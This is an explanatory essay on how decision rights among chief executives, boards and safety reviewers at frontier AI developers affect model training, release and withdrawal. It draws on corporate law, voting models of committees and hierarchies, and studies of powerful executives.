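# How executive structure shapes safety decisions at frontier AI developers

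## Who decides whether an AI model is released or stopped

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They decide largely for themselves whether to train a model further, use it internally, release it to the public or withdraw it. How a developer divides that authority among its chief executive, safety staff, board and owners affects who can stop a dangerous step and whether anyone does.

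The law sets some conditions on releasing or stopping a model but mostly leaves open who decides. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model crosses a danger threshold. The framework must also describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use one "extensively" in-house. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to go ahead with a model only if its severe risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks from the board down to the operating teams. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, reproduces both sets of provisions. Under both, the company picks the decision-maker and sets most of the thresholds.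 *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders, so much earlier activity falls under lighter rules.

### Chief executives, boards and owners

A chief executive is a company's most senior manager, who runs it from day to day and reports to the board of directors. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* places a company's affairs under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore give some of the board's powers to other people. Delaware courts also defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, so a judge is unlikely to stop a model release.

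In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) split a company's decisions into four steps: proposing, ratifying, implementing and monitoring. They argued that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate the people who propose and implement decisions from those who ratify and monitor them. The board is the highest body that ratifies and monitors decisions. It also hires, pays and dismisses the top managers.

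An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no close financial tie to its management. In Fama and Jensen's account, these directors arbitrate between managers and handle matters in which managers have a personal interest, such as their own pay. Fama and Jensen expected the directors to do this properly because their careers elsewhere depend on a reputation for it. But the argument is about protecting shareholders' money. Fama and Jensen did not address whether concern for reputation would also lead a director to hold back a profitable model that endangers the public.

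Shareholders usually elect a company's board, and a controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide the election alone. If that shareholder is also the chief executive, the board can dismiss them as chief executive, but they can then replace the board.

Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh other people's interests only so far as this benefits the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control Transaction* (2026). The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) instead requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The directors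 still make the decision, but they must consider these other interests. Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in a dispute over the sale of a company, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). There is therefore little case law to show how the balancing requirement would apply to a question of AI safety.

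### One model, five decisions

Suppose a developer with a conventional management structure plans a new model called Heron. At each stage of Heron's life, people in the company hold decision rights, which are recognised powers to propose a step, approve it, veto it, halt it once it has started, or override someone else's decision. The company might divide these rights roughly as follows.

| Decision point | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can veto | Who can halt | Who can override |
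|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Head of research | Chief executive, through the computing budget | Board, if spending on that scale needs its consent | Head of research | Board |
| Continued training | Nobody; the run goes on by default | Nobody, unless the company has set checkpoints | Safety reviewers, at a checkpoint, if the rules allow | Staff running the computation; head of research | Chief executive |
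| Internal deployment | Research and engineering teams | Head of research | Security or safety lead, if the rules allow | Staff who run the internal systems | Chief executive |
| External deployment | Product team | Chief executive or a delegate | A safety committee at some companies; elsewhere safety staff only advise | Chief executive; operations staff on instruction | Board |
| Withdrawal after release | Security or incident-response staff | Chief executive | Chief executive, by declining to withdraw | Security staff, for partial restrictions | Board |

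Real companies depart from this pattern, even in decisions about release, the area where they publish the most. Among the twelve policies that METR compared, the final decision on release rests with the chief executive, a chief scientist, a leadership team or a board committee, depending on the company.

Nobody can test Heron when the company decides to start training it, because the model does not exist yet. Reviewers must rely on earlier models and forecasts, and the decision tends to look like one about money and chips. Once training begins, it continues unless someone interrupts it. Heron may develop a dangerous skill partway through, and anyone who then stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would have a model with that skill. Eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development, and nine include conditions for halting a planned release.

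Next the company's own staff begin to use Heron. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most capable systems to be used internally first, and some to stay internal for their whole service life. The internal version can be riskier than the public one. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. There is also no obvious point at which to decide on internal deployment, because engineers adjust the model and connect it to other systems gradually. A tool that looked harmless in March may have far wider access by June without anyone having approved the change. Stix and colleagues thought governance of this stage appeared to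 be absent in 2025, though they acknowledged that outsiders know little about it. They proposed that an internal deployment team and an oversight board supervise it.

External deployment, making Heron available to people outside the company, is the decision the public sees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, somebody has chosen which tests to run on Heron and which incidents to class as minor, and those choices shape the file the chief executive receives.

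After release, the company can still restrict or withdraw Heron. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with released models, lists measures ranging from blocking individual users, capping the number of requests and removing features to pulling the model from the market or destroying it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few users depended on either model yet. A model that hospitals or banks have built into their own software is much harder to withdraw, because doing so also breaks their systems and may cause deaths.

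### Gates and brakes

Releasing a model normally requires someone's approval, whereas training continues, and a released model stays available, unless someone intervenes. Internal deployment often requires approval at first, but as the model's uses spread, it continues unless someone stops it.

A gate and a brake differ in what happens when no one acts. If the responsible person is on holiday, has not read the report, or cannot persuade colleagues, a gate stays shut and a brake stays off. The same voting rule can therefore have opposite effects. If five reviewers must be unanimous, one who doubts that Heron is safe can block its release, but one who is optimistic about it can also block its withdrawal.

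The power to block a model's release does not include halt authority, the power to stop something already under way. A safety officer whose signature the company needs to release Heron has a strong position before the launch but may have none afterward, because there is no longer a signature to withhold. To stop Heron then, the officer needs halt authority and engineers who will act on the order. Similarly, an engineer who can shut down the servers in an emergency has no say over whether the company launches the model.

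Even when one person can both approve a model's release and withdraw it later, the power to withdraw is usually weaker. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) compares a manager whose prior approval a subordinate needs with one who can only intervene afterwards, at a cost. The second manager overrules the subordinate only if the gain from changing course exceeds the cost of reversal. In an invented example, a fault in a model called Heron will cost the company $6 million, while withdrawing the model would cost $10 million in refunds and broken contracts. Before launch, the chief executive would hold Heron back if the delay cost less than $6 million. After launch, the same chief executive, with the same information, would leave it running. This calculation excludes harm to people outside the company unless someone adds it.

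A company can give the power to halt work and the power to approve it to different people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single government-backed AI project, would give many people the first power and few the second. Any member of staff could trigger an initial halt, though each longer pause would need more senior approval. Training could resume only after the technical teams had presented the board with a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is tolerable. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop the production line by pulling the andon cord. In a rocket launch, many people share the power of approval instead. Controllers poll every station beforehand, and one "no-go" keeps the rocket on the ground.

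### The right to decide and the power to decide

An organisation chart only partly shows who decides whether a model is released. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The gap between them comes mainly from unequal information. A superior who knows little about a proposal will often approve it, because overruling a well-informed subordinate could lead to something worse. Overload and urgency widen the gap. If Heron's chief executive gets a 200-page risk report the evening before launch, the chief executive has the formal authority, but whoever wrote the summary has much of the real authority.

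A safety officer with a written veto may never use it for fear of being dismissed, since the chief executive could appoint a more compliant successor. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing any supposedly independent supervisor by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension."

### Concentrated and dispersed authority

"Concentrated" authority in a company can refer to three things: how many people must agree to take a step or to stop one; whether those people depend on the same superior for their tasks, pay and promotion; and who can remove them.

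A company can disperse authority in one respect and concentrate it in another. Heron, a hypothetical developer, might require five executives to approve a release, all of whom report to the chief executive and can be dismissed by the chief executive. Approval is dispersed, but reporting lines and the power of removal are not, so the five signatures may reflect only the chief executive's opinion. At a rival firm, the chief executive might approve releases alone but answer to a board of independent directors that no single shareholder can replace. This concentrates approval in one person without concentrating the power of removal in the same way. A third firm might have its safety officer report to the chief executive every day but let only the board dismiss the officer. Fama and Jensen expected a similar arrangement for senior managers in general, because managers who told the board unwelcome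 things would risk reprisals from their colleagues unless dismissal needed the board's consent.

The effect of adding people to the decision also varies. Aghion and Tirole observe that when several superiors with different aims share authority over a subordinate, a veto may become more likely, and each superior may examine the proposal more closely. In more collegial arrangements, the subordinate may be able to get his way by playing the superiors off against one another.

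### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides about Heron can make a false approval, which lets an unsafe model or activity go ahead, or a false rejection, which stops or delays a safe one. A company can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a developer that released nothing would never approve a dangerous model. Better information reduces both. *Deployment Corrections* covers both errors in its aim for withdrawals, which is that they should happen when needed and not otherwise.

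Wrongly blocking a release and wrongly approving one can cause different amounts of harm. A wrongly blocked release loses the company revenue, delays benefits to users, and may hand the lead to a less careful competitor, but the company can usually correct the mistake by releasing the model later. Some wrongful approvals cannot be corrected, for instance if thieves have copied the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* therefore recommends simple majorities for reversible, lower-risk decisions and supermajorities for decisions that may be irreversible.

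People who favour concentrated authority argue that it makes decisions faster and responsibility clearer. One person with full power can stop a training run immediately, without assembling a quorum, even if investors and half the staff object. Everyone knows afterwards who made the decision. Responsibility is less clear in a committee, where each member may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. *Deployment Corrections* recommends giving the whole incident response process one clear owner so that the company can act decisively. Fama and Jensen also thought it efficient to combine the management and control of decisions when only one or a few people have the relevant knowledge, though they had small firms in mind and expected the people in charge to bear the financial risk themselves.

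The case for dividing the decision among several people is that one person can be wrong. If a chief executive decides alone and has promised investors a launch date, or has misread a test result, nobody is in a position to catch the mistake. Several reviewers can catch what one misses, provided they are independent. People who read the same summary and fear the same boss will tend to miss the same thing. The power to stop quickly is also of little use if the person who holds it does not want to stop. And because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, a financial stake like that of the owner-manager in Fama and Jensen's small firm would expose the decision-maker to only part of the damage.

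The arguments for speed and for a second opinion conflict less often than their advocates suggest. Speed matters most when stopping a model, and a second opinion matters most before a release, when there is usually time to get one. *Deployment Corrections* recommends a single owner of the process and also discusses letting any of several parties trigger a shutdown. The arguments conflict mainly over who has the final say when the chief executive and the reviewers disagree.

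### The available evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on that conflict, and each has limits. Formal models comparing one decision-maker with many give exact answers, but those answers depend on assumptions about how independent the decision-makers are and how harmful each kind of error would be. Statistical studies of other companies cover thousands of firms, but they measure outcomes such as profits and bank losses, and companies do not choose their structures at random. Accident investigators in spaceflight, aviation and oil drilling have reconstructed decisions almost hour by hour, but they examine failures far more often than nearly identical decisions that turned out well.

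Evidence from the AI developers themselves is more directly relevant, but there is much less of it. Their written rules show who has formal authority, and corporate filings show who can remove whom, but neither shows what happens when someone tries to use those powers. Documented episodes show how authority works in practice, but there are few of them and the participants dispute the facts. Staff have seen decisions that outsiders have not, but those who speak publicly are self-selected, and many left after losing an argument.

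## Formal models of one decision-maker and many

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared markets with bureaucracies. They assumed that everyone who judges projects makes mistakes, and asked how the arrangement of the judges changes which mistakes the system makes. In the 1985 working version, they also applied the argument to the inside of large companies.

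Sah and Stiglitz model two reviewers who each approve a good project with some probability and a bad one with a lower probability. In a "hierarchy", the first reviewer passes approved projects to the second, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a "polyarchy", either reviewer can launch a project alone, and a project that one rejects goes to the other. If each reviewer approves a given project with probability q, the hierarchy accepts it with probability q × q. The polyarchy accepts it with probability q + (1 − q) × q, where the second term is the chance that the first reviewer rejects it and the second approves it. The polyarchy therefore accepts more projects, both good and bad, which means more false approvals and fewer false rejections.

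A "hierarchy" here means a chain of people, any of whom can say no. A chief executive who can release a model over everyone's objections therefore counts as a single reviewer rather than a hierarchy.

### Three reviewers and a release

Suppose three people review a developer's AI models. Each approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 (the figures are invented), and they judge independently. If all three must approve, 72.9% of safe models pass (0.9³) and 0.8% of unsafe ones do (0.2³). If one approval is enough, a model is blocked only when all three reject it, so 99.9% of safe models pass (1 − 0.1³) and 48.8% of unsafe ones do (1 − 0.8³).

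A later paper by Sah and Stiglitz, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), covers the rules in between, where a set number of a committee's members must approve. If at least two of three members must approve, an unsafe model passes when all three approve it or when exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. The probability is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. A safe model passes with probability 0.972.

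Which rule is best depends on how common unsafe models are and what each error costs. Let p be the share of models that are unsafe, L the harm from releasing an unsafe one, and C the cost of rejecting a safe one. Then, for each model reviewed:

expected loss = p × P(approve | unsafe) × L + (1 − p) × P(reject | safe) × C

If p = 0.05, C = 1 and L = 100, the expected loss under unanimity is 0.05 × 0.008 × 100 = 0.04 from false approvals plus 0.95 × 0.271 ≈ 0.26 from false rejections, or about 0.30.

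| Rule | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Expected loss if L = 10 | Expected loss if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Any one of three suffices | 0.999 | 0.488 | 0.24 | 2.44 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| All three must approve | 0.729 | 0.008 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Unanimity is best when a bad release does 100 times as much damage as a needless rejection, and a two-of-three majority is best when it does 10 times as much. Unanimity becomes the better rule when the ratio rises above about 48.

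Sah and Stiglitz gave an intuitive explanation for results like this. The voting rules produce different decisions only when reviewers disagree. In the example, a model that two reviewers approve and one opposes is unsafe about 2 percent of the time. A lone objection is therefore usually mistaken, but rejecting the model is still worthwhile if the harm is large enough. A model that only one reviewer approves is unsafe about 43 percent of the time.

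Sah and Stiglitz assumed that committee members share the same aims and differ only in their judgment of a project. At an AI developer, people may also disagree about L. A chief executive who puts it at 10 and a safety officer who puts it at 100 will want different voting rules, even if they agree on how good the reviewers are.

The 1988 paper also shows that, in general, a committee should require a larger majority when the mix of projects is worse. A larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. Adding members can also reduce both kinds of error at once. Eleven of the reviewers above, deciding by simple majority, would pass about 1.2% of unsafe models and reject about 0.03% of safe ones. Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that if reviewing cost nothing, an organisation could eliminate errors by adding people.

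Reviewing takes effort, and the order of the reviews affects how much. If the three reviewers work one after another and stop at the first rejection, they do an average of 1.24 reviews for an unsafe model and 2.71 for a safe one. A committee whose members review at the same time always does three reviews but finishes sooner.

The example also illustrates the strongest argument for a single decision-maker, which is that some people have much better judgment than others. One reviewer who approved 4 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones would do as well as the unanimous panel at L = 100. But such a person is hard to find and keep. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz modelled organisations whose managers choose later managers, and found that managerial quality varies more over time when that choice is centralised.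 A very capable person at the top makes much better appointments and, by the same reasoning, a poor one does more damage.

### Reviewers who copy each other

All these figures depend on the reviewers judging independently, an assumption that Sah and Stiglitz stated in a footnote. If the second and third reviewers both copy the first in half of cases, the unanimous panel passes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104 of unsafe models, thirteen times as many as before. At L = 100, its expected loss rises from 0.30 to 0.70.

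An independent panel using the two-of-three rule lets through the same share of unsafe models as the unanimous panel with copying (0.104), but rejects far fewer safe ones (0.028 against 0.186). Copying therefore cancels the safety advantage of the stricter rule. Adding reviewers would not fix this. Even with a hundred reviewers, if the others all copy the first reviewer half the time, a tenth of unsafe models would still get through.

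Even careful reviewers who decide independently can make the same mistake if they rely on the same test report. Suppose test reports omit the dangerous behaviour of one unsafe model in ten, and each reviewer judges those models as if they were safe. The unanimous panel of three then passes 0.1 × 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.080 of unsafe models, ten times the original 0.008. A reviewer with separate access to the raw test results would help more than another reader of the same report.

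### The same people with a brake

Now suppose the model is already running. Each of the three people independently spots a real danger with probability 0.8. If all three must agree to stop the model, they stop it when there is a real danger with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If any one of them can order the stop, the probability is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

When any one person can stop a running model, 0.8% of unsafe models keep running, the same share that gets through when approval must be unanimous. The shares match because, as Sah and Stiglitz showed, letting a project proceed unless one person vetoes it is equivalent to requiring everyone's approval, as long as coordination takes no effort. In practice it takes some, since a person with a veto has to reach whoever is running the project.

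Letting any one person halt a model leads to more needless stops. If each of three people independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly seeing danger in a safe model, they will halt 27.1 percent of safe models. The risk grows if they can halt a model at any time, rather than only when deciding whether to release it. If the three made fresh, independent judgments every week for ten weeks, the chance of at least one needless stop would be about 96 percent. A power that one person can use alone therefore works best for pauses that are short and easy to reverse.

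### Why overruling people makes them look less hard

In the voting examples, each reviewer's accuracy is fixed. In practice, it depends partly on effort, and effort depends on whether the reviewer's work will make a difference. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority accounts for this.

A superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E, and then picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate has found. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes the project he prefers and she accepts it. His work therefore affects the outcome only when she has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. If getting his way is worth b to him, the gain from extra effort is (1 − E) × b, and he stops working when the burden of further effort exceeds that gain. The gain is 0.9b if she succeeds one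 time in ten, and 0.1b if she succeeds nine times in ten.

Even a safety analyst who agreed with the chief executive about everything would have less reason to investigate if the chief executive was going to redo the analysis. Delegating a decision to a subordinate raises his effort, but the superior then has to accept choices she may not like.

More checking makes people behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Aghion and Tirole contrasted such cases with their own model, in which supervision can backfire. A chief executive who checks whether staff followed the company's security rules is doing the first kind of checking, but one who keeps substituting her own opinion for the team's research on unfamiliar risks is more likely to get superficial research.

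A superior's power to overrule can also discourage people from sharing what they know. In an extension of the model, the subordinate can make the superior's investigation easier by passing on information. If their aims are far apart, the subordinate is better off keeping quiet, because a well-informed superior will overrule him. He would share more if the decision were his. When their aims are close, he may instead share more if the superior holds the decision.

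An uninformed superior has an alternative to approving whatever her subordinate proposes if some projects would harm her and he can prove what he has learned. She can refuse everything until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful projects. Requiring a safety case before release puts a chief executive in this position. This works only if she, or someone she trusts, can verify the evidence.

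In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with many subordinates has little time to interfere with any of them, so they show more initiative. She always benefits from taking on somewhat more people than she can properly supervise. She would do even better if she could promise not to interfere, but nobody would believe the promise. This conclusion is based only on the superior's own payoff. If a report she has no time to read concerns a risk to the public, the public shares the harm from her being overloaded. Aghion and Tirole acknowledged that real authority is hard to measure, which limits how well statistical studies can test any of this.

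### Telling the boss what she thinks already

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines companies that have to judge their employees' work subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. A supervisor wants an employee to work hard at estimating something, but nobody will ever learn the true answer. She can only compare his estimate with her own rougher one, so she rewards him for coming close to it. Careful work brings him closer on average, but finding out what she thinks takes less effort and brings him closer still.

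Suppose an analyst's tests suggest a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the analyst knows the chief executive puts the chance at about 5 percent. Reporting 10 percent is safer for the analyst's career. The chief executive then takes that figure as independent support for her view, even though the analyst, like the copying reviewers in the earlier example, was influenced by someone else's opinion.

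Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, modelled employees competing for promotion and found that they become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives. Severe AI risks fit these conditions quite well. If a developer holds back an AI model, it may never learn whether the model would have caused a disaster, so a cautious analyst may never be proved right.

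Prendergast concluded that a company may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its staff honest, and that the urge to conform tends to make decision-making more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that the first trade-off is not inevitable, because a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports. The Overcoming Bias post raises a different objection. A boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the reports are in, whereas real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they do this because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If that is right, contracts will not help much, because the boss wants the agreement. But a chief executive who does want honest advice can easily avoid this problem by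 saying nothing until the reviewers have written down their conclusions.

Advice can also go wrong when the adviser chooses which options to put forward. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences, except that he ignores the value to her of choosing no project. He tends to recommend projects that look better to her, even when another project would be better for both the adviser and the decision-maker. A product team that saw no value in waiting might push the launch plan that is easiest to defend in a meeting over one it knows is better.

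### Which problems reach the top

Senior people cannot look at every problem. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained hierarchy as a way to use scarce knowledge when it is hard to match each problem with someone who can solve it. In his model, front-line workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rarer, harder ones to specialists.

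Suppose a developer's tests produce 1,000 odd results. Engineers might settle 950 of them and team leads another 45, leaving five for the chief executive. This is an advantage of a layered company, because the people with the most knowledge spend their time where others are stuck. But it works only if the engineers recognise what they do not understand. If an early sign of dangerous behaviour looks like an ordinary software fault, an engineer will fix the fault and close the ticket, and nobody higher up will hear of it, whatever voting rule they use.

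### Leaving the checking to others

When several people share a decision, each may rely on the others to do the work. In the example of a three-person panel whose approval must be unanimous, one reviewer's objection to an unsafe model changes the result only if the other two would have approved it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time. A sole reviewer's objection always changes the result. Reading the report carefully takes just as long in either case, so a panel member has less reason to do it.

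But the reviewers cannot all sensibly reason this way. If two of them sign without reading, the third is the only real check and has a strong reason to read closely. So some members will probably review carefully while others do little. How much this matters depends on how far standards slip. If each reviewer approved unsafe models with probability 0.585 instead of 0.2, the three together would let through as many as one careful reviewer working alone.

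When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers in their model choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy were more lenient than those in a polyarchy because they knew that someone else would check the project too. This can reverse the ranking of the two arrangements. In one version of the model, with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy did better when most projects were bad, although one would expect the hierarchy's extra check to be most useful then. Equal gains and losses are very different from L = 100, so the result does not carry over directly to dangerous AI models. But it does mean that a developer cannot assume the first person will stay as careful after it adds a second signature.

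*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) found that committee members who gather their own information gather too little, because each does the work alone while everyone shares the benefit. It also found that requiring a large majority to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao, 2019) found that when a proposal needs every vote, members who already lean against it have less reason to investigate, because the rule favours them anyway. A sceptic on a safety panel could then block a model's release without having found anything wrong with it. But if someone can choose the members and the default outcome as well as the voting rule, Zhao found that the best committee requires a unanimous vote.

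None of this favours a single decision-maker over a small group. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) examines committees that decide by majority and whose members must make an effort to become informed. Such a committee should be small but never consist of one person. Aghion and Tirole found that splitting the returns from a project among several superiors usually weakens supervision, because each leaves it to the rest. But when supervision quickly becomes exhausting for any one person, several people each doing a little can find out more than one person could.

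Scott Sagan made the same argument about nuclear security. He argued that adding guards can make a site less secure, because guards may share a common fault, leave the work to one another, or take more risks when they feel well protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the number, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. That seems right for reviewers too. In the example, if three reviewers became less careful and each passed 0.4 of unsafe models instead of 0.2, together they would pass 0.064. That is eight times the share that three careful reviewers would pass, but about a third of the share that one careful reviewer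 would pass.

### Competition, deadlines and dismissal

The voting examples cover a single developer, but several companies can each build a similar model, and any of them can release it. The industry as a whole is therefore a polyarchy, even if every company in it is strict. If three developers each consider an equally unsafe model and use the two-of-three rule, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 28 percent. If all three require unanimity, the chance falls to about 2.4 percent. If only one developer tightens its rule, the chance falls much less.

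Competition also increases what a company loses by delaying. If holding back a safe model hands the lead to a rival, C might be 5 instead of 1. A harm of 100 is then only 20 times the loss from a needless rejection, so the two-of-three rule beats unanimity. The company has a reason to relax its procedure even though the model is no less dangerous.

The simple voting calculation also leaves out time. Sah and Stiglitz noted that reviewing a project in successive stages causes delay, during which the project may lose value if competitors act first, as in a patent race. Aghion and Tirole looked at a superior who can investigate only after a proposal arrives and who loses profit while she investigates. The shorter the product's commercial life, the sooner she stops investigating and approves it. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not check at all. They suggested that a subordinate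 might therefore hold back a proposal she would dislike until she had little time to examine it. On this reasoning, a chief executive should be most suspicious of reports that arrive just before a launch.

These voting models leave out what reviewers can lose by objecting, which is their biggest omission for AI developers. Suppose that the written rule requires three signatures, but each reviewer fears dismissal and keeps quiet about half of their objections. Each then approves an unsafe model with probability 0.6, and the panel passes 0.216 of unsafe models, slightly more than a single reviewer who is not afraid. Now suppose that the rule is the same and the reviewers are not afraid, but the chief executive can replace each objector once and ask the replacement to vote. Each seat then gets two chances to approve, and the share of unsafe models that pass rises from 0.008 to 0.047.

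## Statistical studies of executive power, risk officers and span of control

Sah and Stiglitz's models predict that the number of people who must agree to a decision changes which mistakes an organisation makes. Economists and management scholars have looked for that pattern, and for related effects of pay and reporting lines, in stock prices, fund holdings, product recalls and bank losses. If companies with a certain structure do better, the structure may be the cause. But good results may also have led companies to adopt the structure, or something else, such as a cautious culture, may have produced both.

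### Powerful chief executives and the spread of results

When one person makes the big decisions, how well a company does depends heavily on that person's judgment, whereas the errors of several executives who have to compromise partly cancel out. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, therefore expected companies with powerful chief executives to have more very good results and more very bad ones. They tested this with data from 1992 to 1999 on 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding financial companies and utilities.

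The study used three signs of a chief executive's power: being a founder of the company (true in 9 percent of the yearly observations), being the only manager on its board (29 percent), and holding several top titles at once (41 percent). The title measure covered chief executives who were both chair and president, and those who were chair at a company with no president or chief operating officer.

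Adams and colleagues estimated how each company's monthly stock return usually moved with the market, then measured how far the actual return differed from that estimate in either direction. The average gap was 6.5 percentage points. It was 18.5 percent larger when a founder was in charge, after adjusting for industry, debt, the company's size and age, the chief executive's shareholding and several other factors. It was 4.6 percent larger when the chief executive was the only manager on the board. For concentrated titles, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

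In a separate test of how much each company's returns varied over the eight years, founder-led companies were about 22 percent more volatile. The average company's monthly returns had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, the extra volatility would more than double how often such a company lost over 20 percent of its value in a month, from about 1.7 percent of months to about 4.1 percent. Gains of more than 20 percent would become more common by the same amount.

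Adams and colleagues found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average, and founder-led companies were more profitable and more highly valued than others. They warned against designing governance rules around isolated disasters or triumphs, since powerful chief executives produce more of both. They also noted that diluting a chief executive's power makes spectacular success less likely. Shareholders therefore have a good argument for concentrated authority, because they can own many companies and offset losses at some with gains at others. The public cannot offset a catastrophe caused by one company's AI model in this way.

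The study did not measure safety, but the same reasoning should apply. A powerful chief executive's attitude to danger, whether careful or reckless, will shape the company more than a weak one's would. Concentrated authority might therefore produce both the safest and the least safe AI developers.

Volatile results might also lead to chief executives gaining power. A chief executive who has just had a very good year can demand more power, and a board facing a crisis may grant it to speed up decisions. Adams and colleagues checked the order of events and found that extreme results became more likely in the two years after a chief executive became the only manager on the board, but did not make that change more likely.

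Founders come and go too rarely for such a test. Instead, Adams and colleagues used the number of founders a company had and whether they had died before 1992, two facts that affect whether a founder is in charge but should not otherwise affect volatility. They estimated that having a founder in charge raised the standard deviation of monthly returns by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 in the simpler analysis. An effect of 8.9 points would nearly double the average company's volatility, which is hard to believe, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

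The effect also depended on how much freedom managers have in an industry, which Adams and colleagues measured with an academic rating. All three signs of power were associated with more volatile stock returns where managers had a lot of freedom, but power made almost no difference where they had little. AI development would probably rate high, since the law leaves so many decisions to the companies.

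### The chair of the board

Adams and colleagues found no relation between the concentration of titles in the chief executive and average profitability or market value, and no reliable relation with the volatility of stock returns, although profits varied more over time where titles were concentrated. These results give little reason to expect much from separating the roles of chief executive and board chair, as governance reformers often propose. But they are a weak test of that change because the measure combines the chair's role with the president's, and the chief executive was also the chair in 86 percent of the observations, which left few companies with a separate chair for comparison.

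It also made no difference to volatility whether the chief executive helped to choose new directors. Adams and colleagues suggested that nominating committees may consult the chief executive even when the chief executive is not a member. They noted that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company.

Having a second manager on the board seemed to matter more. It was associated with about as large a reduction in stock volatility as an extra 22 years of company age. Such a manager knows the business first-hand and can contradict the chief executive in front of the directors. A safety chief with a board seat might do the same, but the study did not distinguish between managers by job.

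### How much a chief executive matters

Bris and Zargari concluded that chief executives explain only about 2 percent of the variability in stock returns, and argued that the methods of earlier studies could not rule out chance (reported in Board Agenda, 2021). This does not contradict Adams and colleagues, who compared types of company rather than individual leaders, but it means that stock prices are a very noisy way to judge anyone's decisions.

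Zheng, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, makes a more direct case for powerful chief executives. In uncertain times, boards dismiss them less often than other chief executives. Zheng found that they also performed better and were not paid more, which suggests that boards keep them because they are useful, not because they are too entrenched to remove. They may be useful, Zheng suggests, because they are more willing to share information with the board and can act faster.

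The point about information runs against a common worry about powerful executives. A chief executive whose position is secure has less reason to hide bad news, because he is less likely to expect the board to use it against him. If that holds at AI developers, weakening the chief executive could leave the board less well informed about safety. However, good performance in Zheng's study means good results for the company. A chief executive might tell the board everything about falling market share but much less about risks to people outside the company.

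### Mutual funds as a test of voting rules

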